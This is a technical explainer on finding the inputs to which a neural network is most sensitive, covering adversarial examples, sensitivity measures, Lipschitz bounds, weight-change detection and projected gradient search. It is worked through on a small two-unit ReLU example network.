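# Searching for the inputs to which a neural network is most sensitive

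## The search problem and the basic terms

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list of numbers, such as a score for each object the image might show. Most slight changes to an input change the output only slightly, but some change it a great deal. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and a change to the weights affects the output far more at some inputs than at others. *Input sensitivity* is how much the output can change when the input changes slightly and the weights stay fixed. *Weight sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the weights change slightly and the input stays fixed. The same input can have the highest sensitivity of one kind and zero sensitivity of the other.

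Interest in input sensitivity grew out of research on image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that computed changes hardly visible to a person could make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise of the same size does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Damaging changes are therefore rare among all possible changes, and finding them takes a search.

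People run such searches for different reasons. Attackers want inputs that fool the network, and defenders want to find those inputs first. Engineers of safety-critical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, want a limit on how much a disturbed sensor reading can change the output. The owner of a network that runs on someone else's servers wants inputs whose outputs would reveal altered weights. Customers of a language-model service can watch for an unannounced change of model by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the top prediction. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) relies on the fact that a change of model is very likely to break such ties. Some people also hope that unusual sensitivity might reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that a particular input pattern activates,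 but this is still contested.

### Networks, gradients and norms

A neural network is built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. When people talk about changing a network's weights, they usually mean the biases too.

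The most important activation function here is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is *on* when its sum is positive and *off* otherwise. A classifier is a network that scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The raw score, before conversion to a probability, is called the logit. Class confidence is the score of a class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive for the class the network picks and close to zero when the decision is close.

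A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each number it depends on increases. The input gradient gives one rate per input number with the weights held fixed, and the weight gradient gives one rate per weight with the input held fixed. Training adjusts the weights using the weight gradient of the loss, which is a measure of error.

Calling a change small requires a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a list of numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general family, and three of its members dominate this field. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest absolute value. The choice matters a lot in high dimensions. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.1, the change has size 78.4 in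 the ℓ1 norm, 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, so its value should be given together with the norm.

### An example network and its linear regions

A network small enough to check by hand helps with everything that follows. It takes one number x between 0 and 1 and has two ReLU units:

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5)

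The network outputs class 1 when f exceeds 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. Both units are off up to x = 0.4, so f is 0. Past 0.4 the first unit switches on and f rises with slope 10, reaching 1 at x = 0.5. The second unit switches on at that point and adds a slope of −10, which cancels the first unit's slope and keeps f at 1. The output changes from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0.45.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | f(x) | Slope |
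|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.4 to 0.5 | 10x − 4 | 10 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is an activation pattern, the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off for a given input. Two units have four possible patterns, but only three occur here. The fourth, with the first unit off and the second on, would require x to be at most 0.4 and also greater than 0.5, which is impossible. Petersen and Zech reach the same count from the general rule that the sum of two functions of a single variable has at most as many straight pieces as the two have together, minus one. A single ReLU has two pieces, so the example can have at most three.

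The set of inputs that share one activation pattern is a linear region, and on it any ReLU network, however large, is a linear function plus a constant. The reason is simple. Once the states of the units are fixed, an "on" unit multiplies its sum by 1 and an "off" unit multiplies it by 0. For a network with one hidden layer this gives

f(x) = B·S·(A·x + a) + b

where A and a hold the weights and biases of the hidden layer, B and b those of the output layer, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With S fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes out the same argument for any number of layers. Each region is also a convex polyhedron, as *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) points out, because every "on" or "off"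 amounts to one linear inequality on the input.

Neighbouring regions can have the same linear function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the example of a layer whose units are all off, which lets units in earlier layers switch without affecting the output. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats such coincidences as negligible, on the grounds that they occur only for a set of weights with measure zero. That seems too optimistic for deep networks, because a layer whose units are all well below their thresholds stays off when the weights change slightly. For a search, the only harm is some wasted effort from visiting two regions where one would be enough.

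### Three search problems

**The worst perturbation of one given input.** Take an input x₀, keep the weights fixed, and allow any change δ within the budget. The local problem is to find the δ that

maximises ‖f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the example, with ε = 0.02 and x₀ = 0.44, moving the input up to 0.46 raises f from 0.4 to 0.6 and changes the class from 0 to 1. At x₀ = 0.6, no change within the budget has any effect.

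The literature states this problem in several ways. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, maximise the loss on the correct label instead of the raw output change. Szegedy and colleagues instead fix the wrong label they want and look for the smallest δ that produces it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the distance from an input to its closest adversarial example the minimum adversarial distortion, which is 0.15 for x₀ = 0.6 in the example network. They also note that the fixed-budget and minimum-distance versions of the problem are related. A solver that can determine whether a given budget is enough to change the answer can find the smallest such budget by binary search.

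**The input whose worst perturbation matters most.** Here nobody supplies x₀. The global problem is to find the pair x and δ that

maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, over all valid inputs x.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) explains why a designer might need a global result. A local result covers only one input, but a control system will meet inputs that nobody has listed in advance, and running a local check on each as it arrives is too slow for most practical systems. The paper's example is a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm. The output can move by at most 0.125 from its value at (0, 0), but by up to 0.2 over all starting points. In this report's example network, with ε = 0.02, the global maximum also happens to be 0.2, and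 every x from 0.4 to 0.5 attains it.

"Matters most" needs a careful definition when the output is a class. Any classifier that uses more than one class on a connected set of inputs has inputs right beside a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can flip the class, so no such classifier can be robust at every input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports an argument to this effect and finds no agreed definition of global robustness across studies. One solution is to weigh each flip by how confident the network was before the change. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the smallest class confidence above which the perturbation cannot change the class of any input. If class 0 in the example has a fixed score of 0.5, this threshold is 0.2 for ε = 0.02. The input 0.47 has f = 0.7, so its confidence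 in class 1 is 0.2, and lowering the input to 0.45 is just enough to change the class.

**The input whose output moves most when the weights change.** Write W for the weights and Δ for a change to them. The weight problem is to find the x that

maximises ‖f(x; W + Δ) − f(x; W)‖.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018) pose the problem this way in *VerIDeep* and call the solutions sensitive samples. The search is still over inputs, as in the global problem, but the network then changes while the input stays fixed.

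Suppose somebody changes the first factor of 10 in the example network to 11. The output then rises by ReLU(x − 0.4), which is 0 for every input up to 0.4, 0.05 at x = 0.45 and 0.6 at x = 1. The best input for detecting this change is x = 1, which lies in the flat region where small changes of the input have no effect on the output. Shifting the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 instead lowers f by 0.1 at every x from 0.41 upwards, so all those inputs are equally good for detecting it. The owner of a network seldom knows Δ in advance, so He and colleagues replace the unknown difference with the size of the weight gradient. Their method also keeps each sample close to a natural input, so that a dishonest host cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

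### What a found input proves, and what it cannot

Heuristic search finds good candidates but does not prove that none is better. Exact search, if it finishes, returns the true optimum or proves that no qualifying input exists.

Suppose a search on the example network tries x = 0.42, adds 0.02 and measures an output change of 0.2. These two evaluations of f establish that the global maximum is at least 0.2. This lower bound holds however the search found the point. If the search instead tries only x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, it measures no change at either, and the resulting lower bound of 0 is true but useless. A change within this budget can affect the output only for inputs between 0.38 and 0.52, so a uniformly random draw misses that range 86% of the time.

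To prove that the maximum is no larger than some value, we need an argument that covers every input, including those not tried. In the example, a change of 0.02 in x moves each ReLU by at most 0.02. Each ReLU is multiplied by a factor of 10, so f moves by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This upper bound is valid but loose, because it ignores that the second term offsets the first. So far, we know only that the true maximum is between the 0.2 found and the 0.4 proven. Checking the three linear regions closes this gap. Their slopes are 0, 10 and 0, so a change of 0.02 moves f by at most 0.2.

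Large networks have far too many regions to list in this way, and most practical upper bounds resemble the crude argument. They replace the network with a simpler description that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that when such an over-approximation shows that all outputs are acceptable, they are, but a violation it shows may be a false alarm. How loose the bound is depends heavily on the description. For the small network of Wang and colleagues, where the true maximum output change is 0.2, one relaxation gives a bound of 2.85, and a version that tracks the differences between the original and perturbed inputs inside the network gives 0.275.

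A heuristic search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, however long it runs. Mądry and colleagues started a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that searches of the same type will not do much better, but, as they note, it does not rule out an isolated higher peak. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences against adversarial examples that looked successful against the attacks of their day but failed against later ones, which is a reason to take this caveat seriously.

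In a maximisation problem, an exact solver raises the best value found and lowers the proven upper limit until the two meet. If time runs out first, it can still report both numbers, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* uses a method designed to be stopped early in this way. In a minimisation problem, every input found gives an upper bound and the relaxation gives the lower one. For example, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, minimise the margin by which a network's answer stays correct.

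The type of bound needed depends on the purpose. Claiming that a network is safe requires a proven limit on the worst case. An attacker needs only one input that works, and an owner testing for altered weights needs only one input whose output changes enough to notice. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) therefore uses a constraint solver to find any input whose output change exceeds a set threshold, rather than the input with the largest change. The threshold must be above zero because different hardware and compilers round numbers differently, so an unaltered network can return slightly different outputs on two machines.

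## Ways to measure how sensitive an input is

A search for sensitive inputs maximises or minimises a measure of sensitivity, and the choice of measure affects which inputs it finds. The table gives the formulas for six measures that recur in the literature, and their values at three inputs of the example network, f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5), with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.2.

| Measure | Formula | x = 0.35 | x = 0.45 | x = 1 |
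|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the input gradient | ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest output change | max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest class change | min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets another class | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | max ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over u ≠ v within ε of x | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average change under random noise | mean of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over random δ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
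| Squared weight gradient | ‖∇_W f(x; W)‖² | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.61 |

The noise here is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, and the weight gradient covers only the two output weights, 10 and −10. For distance, unlike the other measures, a smaller value means a more sensitive input. The six measures rank the three inputs in five different ways, and only distance and the noise average give the same ranking.

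### Gradients and Jacobians

The input gradient is the measure that takes the least computation, because it needs only a single backward pass through the network. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and stacking them as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Two common measures of its size are the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest output change per unit of input change, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

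*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J measures how much the output changes on average when small random noise is added to the input. Suppose each input number receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a small variance σ². The output then changes by about Jδ, where δ is the list of noise values. The average of ‖Jδ‖² is σ² times the squared Frobenius norm, because the cross terms between independent noise values average to zero.

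This result helps explain why random noise does so much less damage than a computed change. Take a network with one output, d inputs and gradient g. The noise typically has length σ√d but changes the output by only σ‖g‖. A step of the same length along the gradient changes the output by σ√d·‖g‖, which is √d times as much. For an image of 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

A gradient describes only the linear region that contains the input. At x = 0.35 the gradient is 0, even though a steep region begins at 0.4. Novak and colleagues therefore also count how many units switch on or off as the input moves along a path, for example as an image slides sideways. The count shows how often the linear function may change along the path, but not by how much.

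### Output changes over a finite distance

The largest output change within the budget depends on those other regions. From x = 0.35, a step of 0.15 reaches x = 0.5 and raises f from 0 to 1. From x = 0.45, where f is 0.5, the output can rise or fall by at most 0.5. By this measure, x = 0.35 is therefore the more sensitive input, even though its gradient is zero and the gradient at x = 0.45 is 10.

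That ranking holds only for large budgets. With ε = 0.02 the largest change is 0 at x = 0.35 and 0.2 at x = 0.45, and the order switches at ε = 0.1. A single budget can therefore give a misleading picture. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose a whole curve instead, the modulus of continuity:

ω(t) = the largest ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ over all pairs u, v at most t apart.

For the example network, ω(t) is 10t up to t = 0.1 and stays at 1 after that. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t, here 10. It gives an upper bound on the output change at every distance, but the bound is loose at large distances. For inputs 1 apart, the bound is 10, but the output can change by at most 1. Dölz and colleagues give the example of tanh between −100 and 100. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives a bound of 200 across the interval, but the function never changes by more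 than 2.

One way to estimate the curve without access to the weights is to compare the network's outputs for all pairs of points in a data set. For a network with a single linear layer, this gave a Lipschitz constant of 1.11, against an exact value of 1.12. The estimate can never exceed the true value, because the data set contains only some of the possible pairs of inputs. The limit on the error requires data points close to every possible input, which no data set of images can provide.

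Some networks have a finite Lipschitz constant only over a bounded region. Luo and colleagues point out that this is true of standard self-attention, the operation most language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so no single constant holds for all inputs.

### The distance to a class change

For classifiers, the most direct measure is the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) accepts any class other than the correct one for the perturbed input, so an input that the network already misclassifies has distance 0.

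The distance does not measure how much the scores change. An input whose two top scores are nearly tied can rank as the most sensitive even if changing the input hardly changes the scores. The distance is also defined only for classifiers, so it does not apply to a network that predicts a temperature or a steering angle.

The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest class change. Suppose the class confidence at x is m, and its Lipschitz constant within a distance R of x is L. A change to x shorter than both R and m/L cannot bring the confidence down to zero, so it cannot change the class. Luo and colleagues also give a version for when only K, the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores in the ℓ2 norm, is known. L is then at most √2·K, because two scores can move in opposite directions.

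The guaranteed distance depends on the choice of R. At x = 0.6 in the example, if class 0 has a fixed score of 0.5, the confidence is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.15. With R = 0.2, the region includes the steep part of f, so L is 10 and the guaranteed distance is only 0.05. With R = 0.1, f is flat throughout the region, and the guaranteed distance rises to 0.1.

Errors in L cause errors in the guaranteed distance. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) compared several estimates with exact values for small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from gradients at sampled points, was 37% too low on average, which would make the supposedly safe distance 59% too long. Multiplying the norms of the layers gave a valid upper bound, but it was 213% too high, which would cut the guaranteed distance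 to about a third. In the example network, the same multiplication gives √2 × √200 = 20, twice the true constant.

### From pairs of points to single points

The definition of the Lipschitz constant compares pairs of points, which makes it awkward to search for. Jordan and Dimakis prove that a maximum over single points gives the same answer:

L = the largest ‖G‖ over all G in the generalised Jacobian of f at any x in the region.

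Here ‖G‖ is the largest value of ‖Gv‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1, in whichever norms the user has chosen for inputs and outputs. The generalised Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975, is needed because a ReLU network has no ordinary Jacobian at a kink, where a unit switches. At x, it is the set of matrices containing every limit that ordinary Jacobians at nearby points approach as those points close in on x, and every weighted average of these limits. Away from kinks, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At x = 0.4 in the example, the limits are 0 and 10, so the set contains every number from 0 to 10.

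To prove the upper bound, we write the output change between two points as the sum of the small changes along the straight line that joins them. Each small change is at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so the total is at most that norm times the distance between the points. To prove the lower bound, we take a very short step from a point where the Jacobian norm is close to its largest value, in the direction that changes the output most. This brings the ratio of output change to input change as close to the largest norm as desired.

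Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open region, but the first half of the proof works only if the straight line between two inputs stays inside the region. The region should therefore be convex, as Luo and colleagues require in their version. For example, if we remove the inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 in the example network and keep the two flat parts on either side, the gradient is 0 everywhere in the region. But two points just over 0.1 apart can have outputs of 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 10.

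For a ReLU network on a convex region, the theorem reduces the problem to finding the linear region with the largest Jacobian norm. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver, relies on this reduction.

### Wrong gradients at a kink

Software computes gradients by the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of the individual operations. ReLU has no slope at exactly 0, so the programmer has to choose one. For some networks the result is then wrong. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

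I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For positive x this is 2x − x = x, and for negative x it is also 2x − x = x, because ReLU(−x) = −x. The function therefore equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. But if the software uses the slope s for ReLU at 0, the chain rule gives 2 − s − s = 2 − 2s at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis report that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, set s = 0, which produces a slope of 2. Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch implementations often set s = 1, which would produce 0. Both slopes are wrong, and a search for the largest gradient that evaluated x = 0 with s = 0 would return twice the true Lipschitz constant.

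The error arises because two units switch at the same point and their kinks cancel, but the chain rule treats each unit separately and does not account for the cancellation. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule always returns a member of the generalised Jacobian if the network is in *general position*. Roughly, this means that each additional unit at its threshold removes one dimension from the set of inputs where this happens, so with d input numbers, at most d units can be at their thresholds together. The identity example violates this condition because it has only one input number and two units reach their thresholds at the same point. The main example network satisfies it because its units switch at different points, 0.4 and 0.5.

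The weights that violate the condition have measure zero, so random weights almost never do. But people build networks that violate it on purpose. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, every unit is exactly at its threshold when the input is all zeros, such as a completely black image. With s = 0, the software returns a gradient of zero for that input, even if brightening a single pixel would change the output considerably.

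### Average change under random noise

Random noise is a better model than a worst-case change when nobody is trying to fool the network, for example when a sensor is slightly unreliable. The noise average in the table ranks x = 0.45 above x = 0.35, the reverse of the worst-case ranking at the same budget. Most random steps from 0.45 change the output by 0.5, the largest change possible there. A step from 0.35 can change the output by 1, but five out of eight random steps have no effect.

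For classifiers, *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) measures an input's sensitivity by the probability that the prediction stays the same under a random perturbation. In the paper's example, that probability is 50% at x = 0.45, 75% at x = 0.35 and 100% at x = 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends using such a measure in training as a compromise between training only for average performance, which produces accurate but brittle networks, and training against the worst case, which tends to be overly conservative.

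Noise measures need only the network's outputs, and we can estimate them by sampling for networks of any size. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses sampling to estimate a limit that, with high probability, holds for a network's mean squared error over a whole data set at a given amount of noise. But sampling can miss rare failures. If 10,000 random perturbations leave the class unchanged, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a change is below about 0.03%, but an attacker who can compute a perturbation may still find one that changes the class.

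### The weight gradient

For a small weight change Δ, the output changes by about ∇_W f · Δ, the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. He and colleagues score an input's sensitivity by the squared length of the weight gradient, summed over all outputs. In the example, the gradient with respect to the two output weights is (ReLU(x − 0.4), ReLU(x − 0.5)). At x = 1 this is (0.6, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. At x = 0.45 it is (0.05, 0), with a squared length of 0.0025.

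He et al. treat the squared output change as proportional to this quantity. That is true on average if all directions of Δ are equally likely, but it can fail badly for a particular Δ. Suppose somebody changes the output weights from 10 and −10 to 10.5 and −10.6. At x = 1, the output changes by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, even though this input has the highest score of the three. At x = 0.45, the output rises by 0.025.

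Like the input gradient, the weight gradient can be zero even where a finite change would alter the output. At x = 0.35 both hidden units are off, so the gradient is zero for all the weights in the table and for those of the hidden layer. But moving the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the output there from 0 to 0.5.

The result depends on which weights the measure includes. He and colleagues use only the last layer, because every attack they consider modifies it and, in their view, the output is most sensitive to it. In the example network, the output is far more sensitive to the hidden layer. Adding that layer's weights and biases raises the squared gradient to 400.61 at x = 1 and to 120.25 at x = 0.45, so the ratio of the squared gradients at the two inputs falls from 244 to 3.3.

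Weight sensitivity also depends on the scale of the weights. The example network can be rewritten as ReLU(10x − 4) − ReLU(10x − 5), which gives the same output for every input. Its output weights are now 1 and −1, and the squared gradient with respect to them at x = 1 is 61 instead of 0.61. A change of 0.1 is 10% of a weight of 1 but only 1% of a weight of 10. Comparing the weight sensitivity of two networks therefore makes sense only if we know what kind of weight change is plausible in each.

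### The choice of norm

The usual norms all agree when the input is a single number, but when it has many, the choice of norm can determine which input is the most sensitive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a perturbation δ is limited to size ε in one norm, the largest first-order change in the output is ε times the size of the gradient in the dual norm. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so the effects of all the pixels add up.

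One 784-pixel image might have a gradient of 1 at one pixel and 0 at the rest, while another has a gradient of 0.1 at every pixel.

| Limit on the perturbation | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm at most ε | ε | 78.4ε |
| ℓ2 norm at most ε | ε | 2.8ε |
| ℓ1 norm at most ε | ε | 0.1ε |

The second image is 78 times as sensitive as the first under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets every pixel change a little, but only a tenth as sensitive under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixels. The ℓ∞ budget suits slight noise across a whole image, while the ℓ1 budget is closer to a change concentrated in a few pixels.

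### Logits, probabilities or labels

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and it flattens the output when the network is confident. Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting a value of 1 from earlier literature. In the example, the logit of class 0 is fixed at 0.5. The logit of class 1 has slope 10 at both x = 0.45 and x = 0.49, while the probability of class 1 has slopes of 2.5 and 2.4. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged at every input. But at x = 0.49 the probability is then so close to 1 that its slope is practically zero, although the predicted class still changes 0.04 away.

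This is a problem for measures based on probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, argue that attack-based measures depend too much on the chosen attack, and that Lipschitz bounds are hard to compute for large networks and ignore the network's confidence. They propose the input Fisher information matrix

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ · (∇ₓ log pₖ)(∇ₓ log pₖ)ᵀ,

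where pₖ is the probability of class k. For a small δ, ½·δᵀF(x)δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. Zhang and colleagues bound it by the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared spectral norm of the logits' Jacobian. That bound is too small by a factor of 2 when two classes are equally likely and the Jacobian is the identity matrix.

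They interpret a low value at a confident input as a sign of robustness. The rescaled example is evidence against this, because the value at x = 0.49 falls almost to zero while the decision boundary stays where it was. Logits are safer when searching for class changes, but probabilities can be more useful for other purposes. For example, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted accuracy on new images better than the Jacobian of the logits.

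Some services return only the class label, which can reverse the ranking of inputs by sensitivity. Raising the first output weight from 10 to 11 moves the output much more at x = 1 than at x = 0.45. But the label stays at class 1 at x = 1 and changes from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0.45. x = 0.45 is therefore the better input to test when only the label is visible, although x = 1 is better when the raw output is available.

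### All possible inputs or only natural ones

Most possible images look like random noise, and a network may behave very differently on them than on photographs. Novak and colleagues tested this with a network that classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly. They measured its sensitivity along closed paths through the space of all images, some of which passed through training images. Both the Jacobian norm and the number of units that switched were much lower near the training images than farther away. A search over all possible images is therefore likely to end at one that no user would submit.

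Whether a sensitive input needs to be a natural image depends on the purpose. An attacker who can send any file to a network can use other inputs too, and so can an owner checking whether a host has altered the network's weights, unless the host might notice the odd input. A result about random noise has little practical value for a camera on a vehicle.

Restricting a search to natural inputs requires a definition of them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a program that generates images of a given class. It avoids a uniform distribution over the whole input space because the failures found that way may be meaningless. *VeriFlow* (2024) limits the search to inputs that are typical under a flow model, a generative model that turns simple random numbers into realistic data through reversible steps. Any guarantee then covers only inputs the generative model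 can produce, so it excludes snow-covered road signs if the model can't generate them.

The restriction to natural inputs can apply to the original input alone or to the perturbed input as well. Suppose the natural inputs of the example network run from 0.51 to 1, and ε is 0.02. If only the original input has to be natural, the search can start at 0.51 and move down to 0.49, which changes the output by 0.1. If both have to be natural, the largest change in the output is 0.

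## Heuristic search by gradients and sampling

The standard heuristic search for a damaging perturbation is projected gradient ascent. It repeatedly steps in the direction that raises an objective, such as the loss or one of the outputs, and projects the result back onto the allowed set after each step. Papers usually call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because maximising an objective is the same as minimising its negative.

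### Projected gradient ascent step by step

For a given input x₀, a budget ε and a step size α, the search runs as follows.

1. **Start.** Pick a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input at x₀ + δ. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. **Step.** Under an ℓ∞ budget, add α to every coordinate of δ with a positive gradient and subtract α from every coordinate with a negative one. Under an ℓ2 budget, add α times the gradient divided by its length.
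4. **Projection.** Under an ℓ∞ budget, cut every coordinate of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, shrink δ to length ε if it is longer. Then cut x₀ + δ back to the valid range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1.
5. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and remember the best point.
6. **Restart.** Begin again from a new random δ, and keep the best result of all runs.

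The last cut in step 4 cannot break the budget. Since x₀ is itself valid, the cut only moves coordinates closer to x₀.

In the example network, with x₀ = 0.44 and ε = 0.02, a search that tries to raise f might start at δ = 0.005, which is x = 0.445. The gradient there is 10, so the search moves up by a step of 0.01 to 0.455, and then by another to 0.465. That is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.46. The output has risen from 0.4 at x₀ to 0.6, the largest change possible within the budget.

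The random start matters even where the network is steep. If the objective is the squared output change, its gradient at δ = 0 is always zero because the objective is at its minimum there. For a network with a single output, the search can instead be run twice from δ = 0, once to raise f and once to lower it.

### Searching for the input and the perturbation together

In the global problem, x can move as well. The objective for a network with one output is

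D(x, δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x),

and its two gradients are

- with respect to δ: ∇f(x + δ)
- with respect to x: ∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x).

Each step updates both x and δ. The projection keeps δ within the budget and ensures that x and x + δ are both valid inputs. A separate search for decreases in the output is unnecessary, because swapping the two points turns a decrease into an increase.

Suppose the search on the example network starts at x = 0.39 and δ = 0.015, with ε = 0.02 and steps of 0.01. The perturbed input 0.405 is on the slope and x is not, so the gradients of the output change with respect to x and δ are both 10. One step moves x to 0.40 and δ to 0.025, which the projection reduces to 0.02. The output change grows from 0.05 to 0.2, the global maximum. If both points are on the slope, the gradient with respect to x is 10 − 10 = 0, so only δ moves. Leaving x in place does no harm here because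 the slope is equally steep everywhere.

### Restarts and narrow regions

A search that starts with both points on the same flat part never moves, because both gradients are zero. If each search starts with δ = 0 and x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its chance of starting on the slope is 0.1. The chance that n starts all miss the slope is 0.9ⁿ, so 22 starts give about a 90% chance that at least one lands on it.

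Success becomes much less likely as the number of input coordinates grows. Suppose a network responds only when each of d coordinates falls in an interval of length 0.1. Each start then succeeds with probability 0.1ᵈ, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3 × 10ᵈ starts, or 2,300 for three coordinates and 23 billion for ten.

Most trained networks are easier to search than this, because gradients over a wide area lead towards the damaging inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much easier. It reports how many counterexamples (inputs that violate a required property) each program found in the annual competition. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline, finds counterexamples only by projected gradient search, and SobolBox searches by sampling. The winner, α,β-CROWN,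 also divides the problem into parts and computes bounds for each.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Logic formulas written as networks (SAT ReLU) | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 33 | 33 | not entered |
| Deliberately hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 45 | 0 | not entered |

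On the sentence and image classifiers, plain gradient search found as many counterexamples as the winner. The competition's benchmark of small vision transformers also suggests that other methods find few counterexamples that gradient search misses. Its designers removed every image for which a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found a counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, no program found a counterexample in the 200 remaining problems, and α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of them have none.

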